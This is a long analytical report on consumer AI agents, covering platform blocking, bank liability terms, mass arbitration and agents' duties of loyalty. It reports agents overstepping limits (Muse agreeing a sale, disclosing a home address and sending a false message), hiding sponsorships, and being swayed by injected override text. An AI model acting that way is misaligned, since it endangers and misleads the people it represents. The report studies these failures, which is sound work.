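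An insurer or a regulator could test this prediction by taking several thousand newly refused claims and sending a randomly chosen half of the patients an AI-drafted appeal, ready to sign. It would then compare approvals across everyone in the two groups, including patients who never sent the appeal. The comparison would need to separate refusals over missing paperwork from disagreements about whether a treatment is necessary, and patients who had appealed before from those who never had. If the prediction is right, most of the extra approvals would go to patients who had never appealed before and whose claims lacked only a document.

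## What do institutions do when individuals bring agents?

Most of what people have won with AI tools so far came from institutions that had not yet adapted to the tools. A well-written appeal, for example, may stop working once an insurer gets ten times as many. By late 2026, some companies were blocking agents and others were using their own. Companies can also change their prices, while courts and complaint offices have to deal with all the filings they receive.

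### Shutting agents out

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse from its store on 20 September 2026, the month Muse launched. Meta had declined a request to leave Amazon out, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup with a message that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to.

Amazon argues that an app that buys things for customers should operate openly and let each shop decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Amazon also complains that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages, though a shopper who only wants the lowest price might prefer that. According to Jones Day's *Authorized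 by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued over a similar product, says Amazon is protecting its advertising and upselling. Amazon could have this motive and still be right about the security risk.

Other companies followed within weeks. Yelp, Delta Air Lines, JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab have blocked agents, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). 何 (2026) adds in *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手* that Booking Holdings, the online travel company, refuses to work with agents because it can't guarantee hotel rooms, verify travellers' identities or handle complicated cancellations through them.

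| Company | What outside agents can't do | What the company allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shop without its permission | Agents on public pages, if they identify themselves |
| Yelp | Use the site without paying | Agents whose makers license its data |
| Delta | Book tickets for customers | Nothing yet, but it is evaluating the technology |
| JPMorgan Chase | Log in to accounts or act on them | Read-only access to balances through intermediaries |
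| Charles Schwab | Log in with a client's password | A controlled channel for balances and research, without transfers |

Yelp's rule amounts to a fee, and the company expects to earn tens of millions of dollars a year by licensing its reviews and other data to AI companies. Meta can easily afford a licensing fee, but a charity that offers a free agent to tenants or debtors may not be able to.

A website may also block an agent without having a policy against agents. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes sites that block agents for security, sites that mistake them for scrapers (programs that copy content in bulk), and companies that block them by choice. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but neither company necessarily chose to block them. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing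 their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, points out that some agents trigger systems built to stop scraping and fraud.

If an agent identifies itself, shops are less likely to mistake it for a scraper and block it, but shops that don't want agents can also block it automatically more easily.

### Banks and brokerages

Banks have a better security argument than shops for blocking outside agents, because a shop can take back a jacket but a bank may be unable to recover a transfer. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited security when he said the bank was blocking them. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab also blocks agents that try to log in for clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, says the problem is outside software that borrows a client's password and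 then operates beyond Schwab's control, not AI itself. Schwab stops dozens of attempts to move clients' money each week, which is very few for a firm of its size.

The restrictions may also protect the profits banks make by paying little interest on deposits. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026) reports a warning from Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that agents could start a new kind of bank run by constantly moving deposits to wherever they earn most. American current accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. A $10,000 balance would therefore earn about $10 a year in an average current account and $330 to $500 on one of those platforms or at one of those online banks.

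Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, calls this fear completely overblown, because accounts with higher rates have long existed and customers can switch online in minutes. But many customers have left their money where it is, and an agent could move it for them without being reminded. If Scharf is right, a bank would lose little by letting agents move money to an account in the customer's name at another bank. That would carry less risk than letting them pay strangers, although a thief could still try to open such an account.

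An agent that can see a balance but can't transfer it only partly improves the customer's outside option. It can find a better rate and explain how to get it, but the customer still has to open the account and move the money. That effort may be what kept them from switching before.

### Letting agents in at the customer's risk

A bank can also allow agents but hold customers responsible for the agents' mistakes. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports on new terms that took effect on 24 November. According to NPR, customers who give an agent their login details are solely responsible for whatever it does, and the bank can block any AI tool. 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) reports that Citibank's new terms go further and hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

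This is understandable, because the banks didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it, and may have no contract with its maker. Agents do make mistakes. NPR spoke to a user whose agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. No federal law fully settles how to divide losses from such mistakes among the maker, the user and the bank.

But the terms put the risk on the party least able to bear it. A bank or an agent's maker could spread the losses from agents' mistakes over millions of accounts, much as Galanter's insurers spread the risk of trials. Suppose an agent saves a customer $100 a year but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of making a mistake that costs $2,000. The expected loss is $20 a year, so the customer comes out $80 ahead on average. A customer with healthy savings should accept that, but someone who couldn't pay the rent after losing $2,000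 might reasonably refuse. Liability terms like these could therefore widen the gap between richer and poorer customers even if everyone has the same agent.

Several of these banks are also building their own assistants, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Schwab's is called Charley. Like other "bowling-shoe" agents that platforms lend to visitors, these assistants can find a document or explain a fee, but a bank has little reason to build one that tells customers to move their savings elsewhere.

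### Who is shopping, the user or the agent?

Amazon's case against Perplexity is the main American test so far of whether a company can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it couldn't use the store, and sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public part of the site, but Comet did neither.

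Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar law in California. The federal law penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and lets the computer's owner sue over losses of at least $5,000. A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. An appeals court lifted that order on 4 August.

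The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing the store because its servers directed the assistant. The court rejected this argument in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), reasoning that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly and that the law applies to persons, while the assistant is only a tool. It therefore concluded that the user was the person accessing Amazon.

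The judges were also wary of criminalising ordinary shopping, because if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, its users might have been guilty of helping. The law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused.

Amazon had to show that it would probably be harmed without the order, and its evidence was weak. It submitted statements that the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery or product, which could put customers off Amazon. The court found this too abstract, especially since customers had chosen to use the assistant. Amazon's security expert had given one example involving a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon.

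The decision gives users only limited help because the court confined it to the facts about Comet and the meaning of "access" in these laws. Muse works differently, since Meta gives each user's agent its own computer in the cloud. If that computer contacts Amazon, it is harder to argue that only the user's machine does. A court might still treat the cloud computer as the user's tool, but this opinion doesn't settle that.

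The court also left Amazon free to regulate its store through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then Amazon had already blocked Muse, which required no court order. Unless a law requires a company to admit agents, it can block one that a user has every right to send.

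### Who can afford to refuse?

Meta responds to these blocks by arguing that businesses that turn away agents also lose the customers using them. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened the shops on its network to agents. These businesses could gain customers as agent traffic grows. Agents' visits to retailers rose 47 percent on Black Friday 2026, compared with 28 percent for human shoppers, according to figures NPR cites from DataDome, a company that screens web traffic.

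A retailer with close rivals may therefore have to deal with agents. That helps someone who is about to buy something, but it does much less for someone who is owed a refund or wants to cancel. An insurer doesn't lose a sale when it ignores an agent's appeal, and a landlord who won't talk to a tenant's agent still has the deposit. Dealing with institutions through an agent may well be easiest for purchases, where customers already had the most choice.

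An institution also can't refuse everything an agent does. A bank can detect an unfamiliar login, but it has no good way to detect that AI wrote a letter the customer signed. Agents that prepare a document for a person to send are therefore much harder to block than agents that log in, but they leave more of the work to the person.

### Institutions' own agents

Large companies were automating their side of negotiations before Muse existed. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Canadian pilot where Walmart began, using a chatbot from Pactum. The chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers of things Walmart uses rather than sells. It reached deals with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent, saving Walmart 1.5 percent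 on average and giving it longer to pay.

With more than 100,000 suppliers, Walmart had left many small ones on standard terms because a human negotiator's time would have cost more than the savings. Individuals don't phone about a $9 saving for the same reason. Agents make small negotiations worthwhile for both sides, so institutions may start to bargain with people they used to leave alone. Suppliers in Walmart's pilot could get something in return, such as a longer contract, but a customer disputing a bill is less likely to.

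Debt collection offers the best test of an institution's agent against individuals. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, using a randomised experiment and a cut-off in the lender's rules for assigning AI or human callers. AI callers were substantially worse than humans at getting people to pay. Human callers who took over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

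The economists suggest that a promise made to a machine may feel less binding. If so, a borrower gains some protection whenever a lender automates its calls. But the lender may automate them anyway, because a 1 percent loss on a $300 late payment is only $3, and six days of human phone calls could easily cost more. The calls they studied also predate the voice systems of 2026, so the difference in persuasion between humans and machines may have shrunk. A borrower's own agent wouldn't feel embarrassed and could check whether the debt is still enforceable before promising anything.

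Companies have sometimes automated too much of their customer service and hurt themselves. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. A year later, its chief executive said quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again. A company's agent can also commit it to things it didn't intend. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said, and made it compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. Wells Fargo's terms similarly make customers responsible for what their own agents do.

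Health insurers provide the clearest example of institutions using automation to refuse requests that few people contest. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that Cigna used a system to compare claims with a list of approved tests and conditions. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and applied only after patients had received treatment. An internal document estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a refusal.

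A process like this is cheap only while few people object. In an invented example, an insurer refuses 1,000 claims of $300 each and spends $100 of staff time on every appeal. With 50 appeals, half of them successful, it pays $7,500 in claims and $5,000 in staff time, and keeps most of the $300,000. If agents raise the number of appeals to 600 and half still succeed, it pays $90,000 in claims and $60,000 in staff time. The insurer might then refuse fewer claims initially, which would help even patients without agents. It might also automate the appeals and cut the $100 cost of each one to almost nothing.

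### If everyone haggles

A company can admit every agent, negotiate politely with all of them and still lose nothing, if it changes its prices. In the earlier example of the service provider, customers who don't negotiate pay 85 and those who haggle with some skill pay 76. Suppose 20 customers in 100 haggle. The firm's average revenue per customer is then

*(80 × 85 + 20 × 76) ÷ 100 = 83.20*

If agents let all 100 customers haggle and the firm changes nothing, everyone pays 76 and the firm loses 7.20 per customer. To avoid this, the firm could stop negotiating and charge everyone 83.20, or it could open at 92.20 and let every agent negotiate the usual 9 off.

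| | Former non-hagglers pay | Former hagglers pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 haggle | 85 | 76 | 83.20 |
| All haggle, firm changes nothing | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| All haggle, firm keeps its average | 83.20 | 83.20 | 83.20 |

In the last row, former non-hagglers save 1.80 and former hagglers pay 7.20 more. This closes the gap between customers but leaves the gap between customers and the firm unchanged. The result is fairer than before if the former hagglers were mostly confident and well-off. Every agent could still truthfully report a discount of 9 from the opening price, and a company that sells agents could advertise that discount.

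The opening price of 92.20 also creates a new risk for customers who never compare prices. Anyone without an agent who pays it in full is 7.20 worse off than before agents arrived. The offer is legal, and the firm's customers with agents gain nothing from it.

The firm can keep its average price only if customers find it hard enough to leave. If a rival charges 70, the firm can charge 83.20 only if customers consider switching at least 13.20 worth of trouble. They initially put that trouble at 15, so an agent that takes over even a small part of the paperwork stops the firm from holding its price at 83.20, and one that takes over all of it forces the price down to 70. Agents that can move customers elsewhere therefore threaten the firm much more than agents that only haggle, which makes blocking logins and transfers more valuable to the firm.

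Competition overturns this result only if the firm has profits to give up. If 83.20 barely covers the firm's costs, including fixed ones such as its network, its rivals can't offer much less for long. In that case, everyone else was paying for the hagglers' discounts, and those discounts end once everyone haggles. The firm could also keep its average price if its rivals raised their prices at the same time. Rents in New York rose when tenants got lawyers, as Collinson and colleagues found, partly because all the landlords in an area faced the same new costs.

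### When the letters pile up

Courts and ombudsmen can't raise their prices or turn people away as easily as businesses can, so extra cases mostly lead to longer waits. Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a week and normally receives about that many. If filings rise by 20 percent, the backlog grows by 20 cases a week. After a year it reaches 1,040 cases, and a new claimant waits more than ten weeks before anyone opens the file.

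Shah and Levy's figures imply that American federal courts now get about 18,300 more cases a year in which someone has no lawyer, equal to about 7 percent of all civil cases in 2025, excluding prisoners' cases. It isn't clear how many of these cases are due to AI, or how much they have slowed other cases. If courts do take longer, people with good claims who would never have sued without AI still gain from filing, while those who would have sued anyway wait longer for no benefit.

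Delay also favours whoever already holds the money or goods, as Galanter pointed out. A backlog helps an insurer that hasn't paid and a landlord who has kept a deposit, but it also helps a tenant who is still in the home. If agents file so many claims that they create a backlog, they could weaken the claims of individuals as a group, at least where the institution holds the money or goods.

Institutions can respond by charging for each case, limiting how many one person may file, or penalising bad filings. In April 2025, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and lenders, began charging claims companies £250 for each complaint after their first ten in a year. It refunds most of the fee if the complaint succeeds, and people who complain for themselves still pay nothing. The fee was aimed at human-run companies that file in bulk, but the same design would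 suit AI because it makes filing many weak complaints expensive without charging individuals who have only one. An ombudsman would have to decide whether someone using an agent is complaining alone or through a representative.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It set the limit after finding that researchers were using AI to submit large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. A similar cap at a complaints office would hardly affect a person with one refused claim, but it could block someone with a long illness and dozens of bills.

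Courts have mostly responded to AI-written filings with penalties, such as fines for citing invented cases. These discourage careless filing, but they punish the person who signed the document rather than the maker of the tool that wrote it. People without lawyers may be the least able to spot the mistakes. A court could instead use software to check filings on arrival for citation errors and missing documents, then send back a list of corrections. This would cost more to set up than fines, but it would help people who have good claims and flawed paperwork.

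### What happened with mass arbitration

Companies have already faced a sudden flood of small claims, partly of their own making. Contracts that send consumers and workers to arbitration often forbid them to combine their claims, and few people bothered to pursue small sums on their own. To make the system look fair, the contracts or the arbitration bodies' rules usually required the company to pay most of the fees.

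From about 2018, law firms used online advertising and standard forms to sign up thousands of people and file each claim separately. A start-up called FairShake automated much of the process for customers of companies such as AT&T and Comcast. When 12,501 Uber drivers filed claims, Uber owed fees of $1,500 per claim, or nearly $19 million in total, before anyone had considered a case. In 2019 Uber disclosed that it would pay at least $146 million to settle with most of the roughly 60,000 drivers who had filed claims or planned to.

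The claims didn't have to be strong to have this effect. If a worker claims $1,000 and has a 30 percent chance of winning, the company expects to lose $300. With a $1,900 fee, fighting the claim costs it $2,200 on average, so it would rather settle for anything below that. Automated filing had turned a rule about fees into a threat worth more than the claim itself. This gave people real leverage for the first time, whether their claims were good or bad.

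Companies tried to escape the arbitration terms they had written. DoorDash, a food delivery company, refused to pay the arbitration fees for thousands of its couriers and asked to settle their claims as a group instead. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate 5,010 claims one by one, with fees of about $9.5 million. Amazon, facing about 75,000 claims over recordings made by its Alexa devices, dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 and let customers sue in court.

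Most companies kept arbitration but changed how it worked. Some rewrote their contracts so that a few test cases go first while the rest wait, sometimes for years. The American Arbitration Association, one of the largest arbitration bodies, introduced special rules for groups of 25 or more similar claims brought by the same or coordinated lawyers. In 2024 it replaced the upfront fee for each claim with a single upfront fee for the whole group, of which the company pays $8,125. Companies no longer owe millions when the claims are filed, though further fees apply if the cases go ahead.

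Courts limited how far companies could go. Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, moved their customers' disputes to a new arbitration body, whose rules let a few test cases set precedents for people who had no part in them. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court found these rules so unfair that it refused to enforce them. But customers needed years of litigation to defeat terms that the company had introduced by updating a web page.

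AI agents could file such claims without a law firm to find the clients, so mass filings might return in a form the new rules don't quite cover. Thousands of people who each ask their own agent to file haven't hired the same lawyer or agreed on a strategy, but their claims may all come from one provider's software and use nearly the same words. If arbitration bodies treat that as coordination, those people will go into the slow queue together. If they don't, companies will again owe a fee on every claim and have the same reason as before to rewrite the contract.

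## What must an agent do to be loyal to the person it represents?

Even where a company allows AI agents, an agent helps its user only if it acts in the user's interest. The law already has rules for people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the central one, a duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit". A human agent also owes a duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. *Law Informs Code* (2022) suggests that, for AI, the duty of care might correspond to the system's capability and the duty of loyalty to its faithful pursuit of human ends.

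An agent can overpay because it compared prices badly, which is a failure of care, or because the seller pays its maker, which is a failure of loyalty. A better model should fix the first problem but may make the second worse because, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out, a model that understands a shopper's needs more precisely is also worth more to advertisers.

Neither duty is specific enough to test as it stands, but we can break them into parts that are.

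| Duty | A check that someone could run |
|---|---|
| Learn what the person wants | Give a test user preferences, leave some unsaid, and see whether the agent asks |
| Respect limits | Allow the agent to answer messages and see whether it also agrees to a sale |
| Keep confidences | Give the agent invented private facts and search its messages for them |
| Resist the other side's influence | Change the order or wording of the offers but not their substance |
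| Avoid conflicts of interest | Change who pays the agent's maker |
| Report truthfully | Compare the agent's account with a log of what happened |

### Learning what the person wants

Users never spell out everything, so an agent has to fill gaps. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and asked agents to choose one of eight products for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same Fitbit in 45 percent of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25 percent of the time. When a user asks only for "a good watch", the agent's choice therefore depends on which company's model it runs on.

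Agents became more sensitive to price when the researchers told them to prioritise it, so asking the user a single question about their priorities could prevent some bad choices. It won't prevent all of them, since Anthropic's book-trading agents often misjudged which book their user preferred even after a five-minute chat.

An agent's duty is less clear when a person's instructions seem to go against the person's interests. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) favours best interests as the standard, because instructions to an AI will always be incomplete. Fulay's *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examined a version of this choice for political decisions, comparing "delegate" models that copied how people would vote with "trustee" models that gave more weight to long-term interests. The trustee models came closer to expert opinion on well-understood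 issues, but where there was no clear agreement they leaned toward the model's own default views.

For example, someone might tell an agent to cancel their home insurance to save $30 a month. A pure delegate would cancel it, and a pure trustee might refuse. A sensible agent would explain the risk once and then do as it was told, because the person may have a good reason it doesn't know about, such as moving out next week.

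### Staying within limits

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out.

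According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse reply to messages, but he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. He also says Muse accepted a very low price without consulting him. Lellouche's *Muse, l'agent IA de Meta, est accusé d'avoir invité un inconnu* (2026) reports that a Meta manager has questioned his account, so some of the details are in dispute.

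If Robb's version is right, Muse treated permission to answer a buyer's questions as permission to settle a price and invite a stranger to someone's home. Each of these needs its own permission. An agent could ask only before steps that are hard to undo, since asking about every message would save nobody any time. Meta says Muse already does this for sensitive actions such as purchases, according to NPR, but a seller needs the same protection as a buyer.

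### Keeping confidences

The most valuable secret in a negotiation is usually the reservation price. Agents often reveal it, as Liu found in tests of downloadable models. Other facts need protection only temporarily. Robb's buyer would have needed the address only after Robb had agreed to the sale and the visit.

An agent can also leak facts to people outside the negotiation. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation by several states into reports that Meta's Muse agent showed users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation hasn't established that this happened, and Meta says each user's agent runs on a separate cloud computer that other agents can't reach. A landlord who saw a tenant's $12,000 savings balance would have less reason to believe that the tenant couldn't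 pay more.

An agent's maker may also keep data that the user no longer wants to share. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the account's whole transaction history within seconds, and that a user who later withdraws access can't take that data back. OpenAI lets users stop its dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but users have to separately request deletion of what the agent has already received.

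An agent needs some private information to be useful. Muse, for example, could find Bob Lindsey's shirt refund only by reading his email. But Lindsey keeps messages from his bank in a different email account, which Muse can't see. Providers could build in the same separation, so that an agent negotiating an internet bill has access only to that bill.

### Resisting the other side's influence

Shops arrange their shelves to influence customers, and product placement easily influences agents too. Allouah and colleagues randomly shuffled the products in their mock shop, along with prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it.

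We can express this preference in money. The researchers fitted a model that gives each product a score, and the agent tends to choose products with higher scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, the relevant part is

*score = 1.22 (if in the top row) − 1.62 × ln(price) + other features*

Two otherwise identical products score the same when the top-row bonus exactly cancels the higher price. That happens when ln(price ratio) = 1.22 ÷ 1.62, or a ratio of about 2.1. The agent would be as likely to choose the product at $21 in the top row as at $10 in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row was worth only 17 percent of the price. (The experiment changed prices only moderately, so a doubling stretches the model beyond what the researchers observed.)

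Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made little difference, and position still influenced their choices when they received a plain list of products instead of a web page. A "Sponsored" label made them slightly less likely to choose a product, but the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised a 10 percent chance of selection to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A shop that gives such labels to its most profitable products could therefore steer agents more effectively than one that sells advertising.

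Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. The researchers had an AI adviser rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, the product's market share changed significantly, in one case by 23.6 percentage points, although the product and its price had not changed.

Agents are also hasty. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors through businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are identical, but an agent can't know whether they are unless it waits for others. If agents never wait, businesses would do better to answer quickly than to offer a lower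 price.

When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. This weakens the hope that agents will help people by searching far more widely than a person would, at least with models from 2025. When agents started with the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

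Some simulated businesses also tried to deceive agents with false credentials, invented claims of popularity and text designed to override their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, while three weaker models sometimes sent every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may do better, but extra reasoning doesn't fully protect them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on websites designed to influence them, and found that extra reasoning changed which kinds of influence worked best.

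People are no better protected against manipulation than AI agents are. In *The Illusion of Choice*, manipulated information reduced the accuracy of human decisions by up to 50 percentage points and that of AI agents by up to 28. A person may therefore be safer with an imperfect agent than alone. The agents' errors are mostly failures of care rather than loyalty, since nobody had paid the agents' makers to produce them.

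### When someone else pays

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Volker Stocker and William Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for companies that influence an agent whose user believes it works for no one else. Stocker and Lehr expect advertisers to become shadow principals. Advertisers pay websites for human attention, and if agents visit the websites instead of people, advertisers have a reason to pay the agents' makers.

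*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this conflict. Each model acted as a travel assistant whose instructions encouraged, but did not require, it to favour airlines that paid its operator a commission. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at around half the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. But when Claude suggested a sponsored option, it failed to mention the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

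The models recommended the expensive flight less often to users with disadvantaged occupations (49 percent) than to those with privileged ones (64 percent), but some sponsors target poorer people. When instructed to promote payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended them to users in financial trouble 71 percent of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found similar behaviour in ten open models. It also found that sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. Few people would think to ask, so this easy defence mostly helps users with high machine fluency, but a provider could have its agent make the table every time. The researchers don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the problem with payday loans, where nearly every response in their tests mentioned a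 lender.

In both studies, researchers told the models to favour sponsors, which a provider needn't do. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would label the advertisements it was testing in ChatGPT and keep them separate from the answers (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). There is good evidence that this separation matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

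| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance. Persuasion by the chatbot had a far larger effect, and the labels didn't significantly reduce it. A rule that keeps advertising out of the advice should therefore protect people much better than a rule that only requires disclosure. But we can't tell how much the persuaded readers lost. When offered a dollar instead of the book, only 30 to 39 percent of each group kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Most of those who kept the book didn't change their minds after learning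 which books were sponsored.

An agent that shops by itself poses a harder problem than a chatbot because, if the user never looks at a page, there is nowhere to put a separate advertisement, and an advertiser can buy influence only over the agent's choice. This conflict of interest may also affect users unequally. OpenAI tested its advertisements on free users and on those paying $8 a month. *Monetizing Intelligence* explains that a company selling both cheaper and more expensive plans has to preserve people's reasons to pay for the better one. The company therefore has little incentive to make the cheaper agent as loyal as the more expensive one.

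Lawyers would object to such an arrangement. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer breaches its duty of loyalty whenever its own interests can shape decisions it should make for users, even if no user is harmed. Correcting one bad recommendation does not remove the developer's interest in the next one.

### Reporting what happened

Agency law also requires an agent to tell its principal what the principal would want to know. Robb learned of the pickup only after the buyer had come to his building, so his agent failed to report as well as to ask. A good report would list the offers the agent received, the one it accepted, any information it revealed and any payment made to its maker. An outsider can check all of this against the agent's records.

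Telling users whether they could have done better is harder. Project Deal suggested that people with weak agents may not notice when they could have. User satisfaction isn't a reliable guide either. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used the chatbots enjoyed shopping more than those who used search, but were no more confident that they had picked the right book.

A provider with many users could supply the missing comparison. It might tell a customer that the agent got $20 off an internet bill, and that half of similar customers got at least $30. But a provider that also sells a premium agent would be tempted to exaggerate how much the better agent could have saved. It would have less room to exaggerate if it reported what other customers actually paid instead of an estimate.

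### How far may an agent bluff?

Loyalty to the user can conflict with honesty toward the other side. The customer in the earlier example would pay up to 85 for a service, and a rival charges 70. The customer's agent might get a lower price by declining to name a limit, falsely claiming that the customer won't pay more than 70, or inventing a rival offer of 55.

American lawyers can do the first two but not the third. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone. But by convention, a claim about what a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as a statement of material fact, because everyone expects negotiators to bluff about that. An invented rival offer does count, and may amount to fraud.

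AI developers' published rules can be stricter. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation but not represent that party's interests. This seems to bar Claude from stating a false limit as well as a false offer, though it can still keep the true limit private. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec framed the rule against misleading people mainly in terms of the user, so it was less clear how a model should treat a counterparty.

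Some legal scholars would object to the stricter approach. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer interferes with loyalty when it imposes its own idea of harmlessness against the principal's interests, and that agents should be loyal except where this would break the law. On that view, an agent that refuses to bluff when bluffing is lawful is disloyal to its user.

How much a user loses from an honesty rule depends on the user's position. An agent whose user can switch to a rival at 70 has no need to lie, and its threat is more believable if the other side knows that it never bluffs. A tenant with nowhere else to go cannot truthfully threaten to leave, so people with poor outside options lose more from the rule. The rule also puts individuals at a disadvantage if only their agents follow it. In Liu's tests, the simulated institutions sometimes falsely said that an offer was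 final, and a company that uses its own software needn't adopt another developer's rules.

Even so, a rule against bluffing is compatible with loyalty if the developer publishes it in advance, since users who want an agent that bluffs can look elsewhere. The rule also protects users from responsibility for lies they never approved. Muse's false message to Robb's buyer helped nobody.

To keep its user's limit secret without lying, an agent has to decline to reveal it every time, whether the limit is high or low. If it names the limit when it is low but declines when it is high, a company that deals with many such agents will soon work out that declining means a high limit.

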